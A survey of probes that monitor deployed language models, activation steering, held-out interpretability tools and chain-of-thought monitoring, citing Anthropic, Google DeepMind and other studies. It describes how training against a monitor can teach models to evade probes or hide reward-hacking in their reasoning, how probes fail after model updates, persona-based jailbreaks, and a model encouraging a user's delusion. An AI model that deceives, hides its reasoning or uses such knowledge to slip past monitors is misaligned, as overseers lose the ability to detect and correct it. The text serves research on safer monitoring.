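Goodfire plans to extend the method to reinforcement learning and show developers, live, which concepts training is strengthening. If developers only watch and occasionally step in, the pressure on the model to evade the tool should be about as weak as with repeated audits. But if they subtract the tool's reading from the reward, the model can get a higher reward by writing answers that the tool scores incorrectly, as it could with Goodfire's hallucination probes.

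## Probes that monitor deployed models

A probe can also read a model's activations while the model answers users. A suspicious score can then trigger a closer check, a refusal or a switch to another model. The two best-documented production systems look for misuse by users, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, rather than deception by the model.

Monitoring with a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

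### Scoring an answer token by token

To stop a harmful answer partway through, a probe has to score each token as the model writes it. But the training labels usually apply to whole conversations. If a harmful answer opens with a harmless sentence, an ordinary loss trains the probe to score that sentence as harmful too.

Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, avoid this by giving each token's loss a weight

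wₜ = e^(zₜ) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

where zₜ is the probe's score before the sigmoid. If a harmless opening scores −3 and a harmful passage scores 3, the passage gets 99.8% of the weight, so the probe loses almost nothing by treating the opening as harmless. In a conversation that is harmless throughout, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalises it heavily.

They also average the scores over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in deployment. If one token scores 8 and its 15 neighbours score −4, the average is −3.25, so one stray high score doesn't stop the answer.

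### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's system guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during each exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Because the probe only sends exchanges to the classifier, it can flag many harmless ones without itself causing refusals.

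Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three that had no probe:

| System | Compute, relative to the earlier system | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

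Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The post also reports an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the 0.38% published for the company's first classifiers. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the earlier system in the table, and the other two systems both refused fewer requests than the one with the probe. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore lower cost.

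It may also improve detection. In a test on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to extract weapons information, the model produced harmful content that the probe missed in about 1.4%. The probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier on this measure but flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers did. The researchers tuned the combination on the test data, which slightly inflates its results. They also cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about very long ones.

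Over more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, people made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness in the full system. At the earlier system's rate they would have found about four, so the improvement is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very few cases.

### Long inputs at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini products. These probes read activations from one middle layer, and only for the user's input.

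The main difficulty was long inputs. A simple probe averages its token scores, so a short harmful request barely changes the result for a long input. If 100 tokens score 5 and 99,900 score −1, the average is −0.99. Using the highest score instead would detect the request, but a long input also has many more chances to produce a stray high score. The researchers selected a probe that takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

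| Detector | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short harmful inputs missed | Long harmful inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
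| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, but the selected probe had been trained only on short inputs. Training an attention probe on long inputs gave a similar overall error but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe also missed 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns, about twice as many as Flash did.

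All these rates depend on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set it by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. Under an earlier weighting of fifty to one, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of short harmless inputs but missed 17% of short harmful ones.

They also tested a two-stage version in which the probe decides cases with very high or very low scores and Flash decides the rest. It made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error margins are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

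### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

The developer could add a second classifier that flags as harmful 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. The developer can then keep the strict probe or lower its threshold so that the probe catches, say, 99% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones.

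| Set-up | Requests the second stage reads | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict probe alone | none | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Strict probe, then second stage | 1,090 | 86 | 20 | 81% |
| Looser probe, then second stage | 50,094 | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |

With the strict probe, the second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses a few harmful requests. With the looser probe, the second stage catches more harmful requests for the same number of false alarms, but it has to read 5% of all traffic. Neither arrangement catches harmful requests that the probe clears. The 2% figure assumes that the second classifier can recognise the probe's false alarms. If both misclassify the same requests, the figure will be higher, so it helps that Anthropic's probe and classifier make different mistakes.

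Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 refusals could be correct. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual share of requests that are harmful.

### What compliance monitors respond to

Companies also use monitors to check whether a model's outputs follow written rules, such as data-protection law. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such monitors use the rule at all. The audit covered activation probes and guard models, which are separate language models trained to flag bad text.

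Their own probe was the difference between the average activations on compliant and violating cases. It reached an AUC of 0.952 across 20 regulatory domains. When they deleted the rule and refitted the probe, the AUC was 0.955, and substituting a rule from another domain gave the same result. When they kept the rule but removed the description of the case, the AUC fell to 0.563, so the probe was recognising cases that sound like violations.

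One guard model, Latent Policy Guard, receives the rules as part of its input. It correctly cited the position of the relevant clause 91–95% of the time, but replacing that clause with one that permitted the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

To rule out shortcuts, Sadhu and colleagues built a test in which neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the answer. An invented example shows the design:

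| | Company deletes the data after 60 days | Company deletes the data after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Compliant | Violation |
| Rule: keep for at least 365 days | Violation | Compliant |

On 800 such combinations, existing probes and guard models scored AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54, close to chance. The best probe fitted on this kind of data reached 0.67. A language model scored 0.507 when limited to a one-token answer and 0.849 when it could reason step by step. The last score comes from only 160 combinations and a single prompt, so it shows that the test is solvable but not how reliable such reasoning would be.

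A company that changes its retention limit from 90 days to 500 therefore can't assume that its monitor will apply the new limit. Moving a monitor to a new domain also causes errors. With a threshold carried over from other domains, the audit's probe wrongly flagged 77–94% of compliant cases. It was better at ranking cases, with an average AUC of 0.728 on datasets it wasn't fitted on, but a simple word-count model achieved the same score.

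The audit used open models, mainly one with 1 billion parameters, and didn't test Anthropic's or Google's systems. Those systems detect fixed categories of misuse, so they don't have to apply a new rule to each case. Anthropic and Google set their policies through the training data, so to change a policy they have to build new data and retrain the classifier.

### Refusals and lost capability

Monitoring doesn't alter the model's weights or activations, so a request that passes gets the same answer it would have got without the monitor. Monitoring can therefore reduce capability only on the requests that the monitor stops.

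That loss can be large. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. When a classifier fires, the system sends the request to the less capable Opus 5, so for a biologist the product was only about as capable as Opus 5. Anthropic describes the classifiers as small AI systems and doesn't mention probes here, but a probe with a low threshold would have the same effect.

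In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, built new training data from them and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, switches to the weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still triggers the switch.

Users can find these switches hard to predict. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a switch, even when the user's question is harmless.

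### Checking the probe after a model update

A text classifier can often keep working when a developer updates the model it monitors, but a probe may not, because further training can shift the activations it reads. This shift occurred with the deception probes in Taufeeque and colleagues' coding experiments, but Goodfire's hallucination probes still worked as monitors after training.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that most probes still worked after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, but that fine-tuning often made them unreliable. The information a probe looks for was usually still in the activations, but it no longer lined up with the probe's direction. Developers can only detect this by retesting the probe, so the paper recommends retesting after any change to the weights. Realigning the activations, which required no labels,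 fixed some probes, while others had to be retrained on labelled examples.

The threshold needs a separate check after each model update. If an update raises the false-alarm rate in the base-rate example from 0.1% to 0.3%, false alarms rise from 1,000 to 3,000 per million requests, and only about 3% of flags are correct. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that developers can restore the intended false-alarm rate by running known harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold to match. With 10,000 such prompts and a target of 0.1%, the new threshold would depend on only the ten highest scores, so it would be imprecise. Testing on harmless prompts also can't show whether the probe still catches harmful requests.

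Using live traffic for this repair is riskier. A change in the share of harmful requests would bias the new threshold, and users could deliberately send requests that distort it.

### When monitoring logs become training data

A monitor puts no training pressure on a model as long as the monitor's results never affect the model's weights. Developers can still use those results to retrain the monitor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a case. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but it put no new training pressure on Fable 5.

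Training the model on flagged conversations is different, because the monitor then helps to label the training data. Suppose a developer teaches the model to refuse every request that the strict probe flagged in the base-rate example. About 92% of the refusal examples would be harmless requests, so the model could learn to refuse harmless requests even with the monitor switched off. The ten harmful requests that the probe missed might enter the data as acceptable conversations. A second stage would remove most of the mislabelled refusals, but the missed requests would never reach it.

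If the developer repeats this after each release, they gradually train the model against the probe. The probe could later flag fewer answers merely because the model's remaining harmful answers resemble the ones it missed.

Reviewers could find such answers by reading a sample of unflagged conversations. In the base-rate example, though, only about 1 unflagged conversation in 100,000 is harmful, so they would have to read hundreds of thousands to find even a few. A developer would learn more by testing the updated model on a separate set of requests known to be harmful and judging the answers without the probe.

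## Steering deployed models

Unlike monitoring, steering changes a deployed model's activations, usually by adding a multiple of some direction to them. Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, it turned the feature up and let the public talk to the steered model for 24 hours as a research demonstration.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes steering a model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic called a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When a user wanted a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The feature clearly affected behaviour, but the bridge also appeared in answers to most questions, including unrelated ones.

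### Anthropic's test on social bias

Later that year, Anthropic tested steering on the same model in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), using 29 features related to social bias and politics at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, scores on two knowledge tests (MMLU and the biomedical PubMedQA) changed little. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and some settings made the model unusable.

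Steering also had off-target effects within the safe range. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in discussions of age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 4%. Anthropic had labelled the features by the texts that activate them, and these labels don't reliably predict the effects of increasing a feature.

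More encouragingly, steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

This evidence is old, and it covers only 29 features out of millions in a model that Anthropic has long since replaced. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later found similar side effects in Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini. Turning up refusal features made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so its scores fell because its answers got worse.

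### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants different behaviour can also write an instruction. Anthropic's early trials suggested that prompting gave about as much control as feature steering, with comparable side effects. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger comparison, using 500 concepts and two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to work a concept into answers to ordinary requests.

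A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. These are the averages over the two layers they tested in each model:

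| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning that learns a change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning that learns a small change to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one steering direction, learned from examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
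| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting improved a lot with the larger model, but steering didn't. With every steering method, the model followed the request less well as steering strength increased.

The low score for sparse autoencoders partly reflects poor feature labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label the features, and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. But in Wu and colleagues' results, LoRA scored well below prompting on the larger model. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares prompting with Goodfire's Auto Steer method and reports that steering had trouble keeping the text coherent.

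However, AxBench tests steering on a task that an instruction can easily achieve. Steering might be more useful where instructions stop working, such as when a user persuades a model to drop its usual character.

### Side effects on other behaviour

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic map of off-target effects. The researchers steered three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. They used only steering strengths at which the text did not obviously break down.

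Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on 33–50% of the other behaviours tested, or 22–33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was a modest 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. Many of the effects were part of a shift towards more elaborate or terser responses, so a developer who steers for initiative can expect longer explanations too.

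Side effects on safety are harder to notice. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three small models, with targets that included hallucination and social bias. They measured side effects as

√(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

so that a rise on one test can't cancel out a fall on another. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgements, moved by about 5% on two of the models and more than 10% on the third. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers, to the left in one model and to the right in another. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have concluded that the steering was almost free.

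Steering with an apparently harmless aim can also affect safety. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering three older models towards complying with ordinary requests, or towards a particular data format, weakened their refusals of harmful requests.

Developers could set a limit on lost ability and then steer as strongly as the limit allows. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests this approach. With a 1% limit, only 37.5% of the steering settings kept both their effect and the required ability. The share rose to 72.7% with a 3% limit, and raising the limit to 5% added little. Even settings that passed could damage abilities the benchmarks didn't measure.

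### Shared directions

The usual explanation for off-target effects is superposition, in which concepts share neurons. In the toy example from the first section, "cat" uses neurons 1 and 2, and "chair" uses neurons 1 and 3. Steering towards "cat" adds (1, 1, 0) to the activations. The reading for "cat" rises by 1 + 1 = 2, and the reading for "chair" rises by 1, because both concepts use neuron 1. Siu and colleagues offer superposition only as a hypothesis for what they observed.

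Overlap between steering directions can't fully explain the side effects of steering. Overlap is symmetric, so steering towards A should affect B in the same way as steering towards B affects A. Ong and colleagues found many pairs where this isn't true. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The similarity of two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A steering direction that barely overlaps with the refusal direction therefore isn't necessarily safe.

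The effects of steering also depend on how later layers process the change. Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects a later one, then applied probes to the predicted activations. In 68–78% of the cases it flagged, the method correctly forecast whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease. Developers could use such forecasts to decide which behaviours to test, but the forecasts are wrong too often to replace the tests.

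### Activations outside their normal range

Strong steering can also produce activations unlike any the model computed in training, and later layers may handle these badly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes this idea in a mathematical model where ability declines as steering pushes activations further from their usual region. The decline is an assumption, but it fits the losses that Anthropic and Wu et al. measured at high steering strengths.

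In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the vector added to steer the model often had to be at least as long as the activation itself. The paper proposes using a second network to move steered activations back towards their normal range without losing the added concept.

Steering in a straight line is especially ill-suited to concepts that lie along a curve. If the seven days of the week lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only about 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight steering with steering that follows the curve, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Following the curve moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while straight steering produced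 outputs far from that natural sequence.

### Prompts that respond in the opposite way

Steering that works on average can still have the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many datasets this happened for almost half of the inputs. The figure was 29–43% of all samples in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), and between 3% and 50% for individual datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

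This can happen because a steering vector is usually an average. Suppose one prompt needs an activation change of (3, 0) to produce the desired answer and another needs (−1, 1). The average is (1, 0.5). Its dot product with the first change is 3, so steering helps on that prompt, but its dot product with the second is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so steering moves the activations slightly the wrong way. The 2025 study found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences in the training examples pointed in similar directions, which a developer can check before steering.

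The reliability of steering also depends on the kind of behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) concludes that steering is powerful for regulating a model's mood but unreliable for enforcing constraints on facts or identity.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Constant steering exposes every user to its side effects, including those whose requests don't need steering. Conditional steering compares the prompt's activations with a stored condition vector and steers only if their similarity exceeds a threshold. If constant steering spoils 5% of answers to ordinary requests, and the condition is wrongly met on 2% of those requests, conditional steering spoils about 0.1% of the answers. When the condition is met, the side effects are as large as with constant steering.

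Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with constant steering at whatever strength worked best. For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective and added only minor side effects. But it made one Llama model more biased, worse at moral judgements and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The system did poorly against social bias because prompts that could reveal bias looked so similar to ordinary ones that it often steered when it shouldn't have. Monitors also have this problem with false alarms, but here a false alarm changes the answer directly, with no second classifier to check it.

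### Limiting activations along an assistant direction

A developer can also make steering depend on the activation itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* to keep models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three open models answer questions as themselves and as up to 275 other characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. The axis is the models' average activation when answering as the default assistant minus their average when fully playing other characters.

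In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks. They drifted away from it when users discussed painful personal experiences or pressed them about their own consciousness. The models were more likely to give harmful answers when they were further from the assistant end. In one conversation, Qwen3-32B encouraged a user's delusion that they had awakened it.

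To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the activation's component along the axis v, which has length 1:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the minimum τ is 2 and the component h·v is 5, then min(3, 0) = 0 and nothing changes. If the component is 0.5, then min(−1.5, 0) = −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and the component rises to 2. Constant steering with 1.5v would also have raised the first component from 5 to 6.5. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) argues that capping should disturb the model less overall because it acts only on activations that have drifted.

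Lu and colleagues chose τ from the components they measured across 912,000 sample responses. The best setting was the 25th percentile, applied at eight neighbouring layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a harmful character to get around the model's refusals. Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65–88% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% reduction, roughly a quarter to a third would still get harmful answers.

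The capped models did about as well as the uncapped ones on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using results on these same tests, which may make the trade-off look a little better than it is. They also replayed several troubling conversations with capping on. Qwen no longer encouraged a user's delusions, and suggested that an isolated user talk to other people.

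The chosen threshold τ is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so capping probably also changes many activations that haven't drifted. Capping also doesn't distinguish harmless characters from harmful ones. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. Capping might therefore make a model worse at fiction or role-play, which none of the four benchmarks measured. The main results compare capping only with the unsteered model, so they don't show whether a better system prompt would have worked as well.

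### A limit set in English

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.97.

The threshold transferred to other languages less well than the direction. English was the only language in which the model's average ordinary answer was above the English threshold. In the other 30, capping would have altered ordinary answers, most of all in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues inferred this from activations without running the capped model, so it is unknown how much worse the answers would get.

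In tests in nine languages, constant steering towards the assistant cut harmful answers from 51% to 23%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the result by about two percentage points at most. A developer might therefore be able to keep the English axis and set a separate threshold for each language.

### Use in products

Golden Gate Claude was open to the public, but only as a one-day demonstration. It is not publicly known whether any company routinely steers the model in a major product. Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that using capping in production remained an open challenge. A company could steer a closed model without announcing it, and users couldn't tell from the answers whether it had used steering, a system prompt or fine-tuning.

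Unlike fine-tuning, steering needs no retraining, and a developer can adjust its strength or switch it off immediately. The same weights can serve one customer with steering and another without. A system prompt has all these advantages too, and it worked better than steering on AxBench. Steering is therefore best suited to behaviour that instructions fail to control, provided the developer tests widely for side effects.

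Steering can change a probe's output even though it puts no pressure on the model to evade the probe. The falsehood probe from the first section gave a true statement a probability of about 0.18 of being false. If a developer steers for some other purpose by adding (1, 0, 0), the first neuron's weight of 2 raises the sum inside the sigmoid from −1.5 to 0.5. The probability rises to about 0.62, so the probe now flags the true statement as false.

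Constant steering at the layer the probe reads shifts all the probe's sums by the same amount, here 2, so a new threshold would correct for it. Capping shifts each sum by a different amount, and the effect on later layers is harder to predict. To avoid these shifts, a developer could read the activations before the first steered layer, or run the probe on an unsteered copy of the model processing the same text.

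## Keeping some tools out of training: a proposed split, and the record with written reasoning

A developer who uses one interpretability tool in training could keep a different one for the final audit. Goodfire suggested this split as an answer to the hold-out argument. Developers have more experience with a similar rule, because several try not to train a model on its written reasoning.

### Cheap tools for training, costly tools for testing

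Goodfire would divide the tools by how much computing time they need. A tool that runs throughout training has to use little enough to be worthwhile, whereas an audit before release happens once and can take much longer. Goodfire suggests training with sparse autoencoders, transcoders (networks that imitate a layer's computation using only a few active features) and parameter decompositions, which split up the model's weights instead of its activations. It would reserve for testing both activation oracles and AI agents that use interpretability tools to investigate a model.

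Goodfire is optimistic mostly because of how good it expects those agents to become. The tools it would keep out of training are currently weak at finding hidden behaviour, so they don't offer much protection even if training leaves them intact. In AuditBench, the activation oracle was one of four white-box tools that averaged only about three points above chat alone.

The tools may also fail together. Goodfire acknowledges that shared assumptions limit how different they can be. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both assume that a model represents concepts as directions, with few of them active at once. If training pushed a concept into a form that doesn't fit this assumption, such as a curve, both tools and a linear probe could miss it.

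Goodfire has more hope for activation oracles because they can learn to recognise patterns that no single direction captures. But an oracle learns from examples, and if those came from the model before training, the oracle might misread a representation that appeared only during training.

### How much a second tool adds

How much a second detector helps depends on how often it misses the same deceptive models as the first. If each detector misses 10% of deceptive models, both miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same models.

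The overlap matters more after training against the first detector, because the first detector misses every deceptive model that remains. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 candidate models are deceptive. Suppose training makes half of those honest and the other 50 now pass the first detector. The developer then audits all the candidates with the second detector, which wrongly flags 5% of honest models.

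| Share of the 50 that the second detector misses | Deceptive models that pass | Chance that a passing model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 21% | 10.5 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 25 | 2.7% |
| 100% | 50 | 5.2% |

Using the first detector only for auditing leaves a risk of 1.2%. The split therefore leaves less risk only if the second detector catches about four in five of the models that training has taught to pass the first.

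Measuring the overlap requires models that researchers know to be deceptive. AuditBench has 56 models with hidden behaviours, so a detector that missed 10% of them would miss only five or six, too few to estimate the overlap reliably. The overlap could also grow once a developer trains against one of the detectors.

In an earlier experiment by Wehner and Fritz, held-out toxicity probes still worked after training, but they were linear probes for the same property as the training probes, so the experiment didn't test a split between different kinds of tool. A developer would also have to recheck any held-out tool, because in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training alone made the deception probes much worse.

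For a more direct test, researchers could take models with planted behaviours and train them against sparse autoencoder features. They could then compare how often auditors with an activation oracle find the behaviours before and after this training.

### Checking a tool that writes explanations

A tool that answers in fluent prose can be hard to check. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a relative of the activation oracle called a natural-language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the rebuilt activation, the more accurate people assume the description to be. Dingeto scores the result as

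r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos(ĥ, h) is 1 if the rebuilt activation ĥ and the original h point in the same direction, and floor is the average cosine for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 therefore means the reconstruction is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

A publicly released autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84. Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time in its descriptions, and the score fell noticeably for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses some claims that matter, so 2% is a lower bound. Still, the descriptions mostly conveyed what a text was about, and a specific fact could usually be false without lowering the score.

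Dingeto found another problem in small models trained on template stories, where the exact content of each activation was known. In all five standard runs, the two halves of the autoencoder developed a private code. To give an invented example, the word "red" in a description might help the second half rebuild the activation for a story about a boat, even though nothing in the story is red.

A separately trained second half didn't share the code. False wording affected the original second half in 53–89% of cases but the replacement in only 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. This supports keeping an independent reader out of training, though the model being read didn't change in this test.

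### Training a model to be easier to read

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the model instead of the tool. During training, small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from one layer's activations, and their error counts towards the model's loss:

loss = next-token loss + w × classifier error

When training penalises a deception probe's reading, the loss falls as the reading falls. In RECAP, the loss falls as the reading becomes more accurate, so hiding the information does not reduce it.

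Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The chosen facts were whether each word on a fixed list had recently appeared in the text. Dingeto measured the result with newly fitted probes because the classifiers used in training might have adapted to the model.

With 64 words, the fresh probes' AUC rose from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99. The next-token loss rose by 0.010 nats (about 1% higher perplexity), which could be chance. With 512 words, the probes did equally well, but the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats (about 15–22% higher perplexity).

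The fresh probes also revealed a failure in an earlier version with 512 words. The classifiers had reached a low training loss by always predicting that a word was absent, but the fresh probes couldn't detect the words.

The method made only the chosen words easier to monitor. It also needs correct labels, which are easy to produce for words in a text but very hard for an intention to deceive. Even when information is readable, the model's behaviour may not depend on it. When Dingeto altered the activations at the layer in question, behaviour barely changed, so a model could keep an accurate, readable copy of some information and do its computation elsewhere.

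The readability also faded within a few hundred steps when fine-tuning continued without the classifiers. In related tests, the accuracy of probes fitted at one point in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps, although the information remained. Realigning the activations restored the probes in all nine cases. A developer who saves a probe for the final audit may therefore have to realign the activations before using it.

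### How written reasoning differs from activations

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and developers use it to look for misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues show why the chain of thought is worth protecting in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). In one OpenAI training run, a monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, while one that read only the actions caught 60%. The team then based part of the model's reward on a monitor that read its reasoning. A little of this training helped, and the concealed cheating that prompted Zvi's rule appeared only later.

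Anyone can read a model's written reasoning without fitting a probe or naming features. But the text leaves out any computation the model doesn't write down, all of which is in the activations.

A model may need to write down intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, but it can leave steps out on easier ones and still succeed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that training against written reasoning mostly changes what a model tends to write when it doesn't need the steps to reach the answer. If so, the written reasoning would remain more informative on tasks that require long reasoning.

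Training also treats written reasoning as part of the output. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens in a successful attempt more likely, including the reasoning tokens, but it changes activations only as a side effect of changing the weights.

### Accidental exposure at Anthropic and OpenAI

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model's attempts. To keep the model's written reasoning informative, developers can show the grader only the answer and the actions. According to Redwood, both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that they sometimes failed to do this.

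| Model | Share of training exposed | Cause or discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Anthropic's priorities on the issue seem to have been unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes (attempts at a task) | Separate technical error that went unnoticed for a long time |
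| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts | OpenAI found it with a new automatic scanner |

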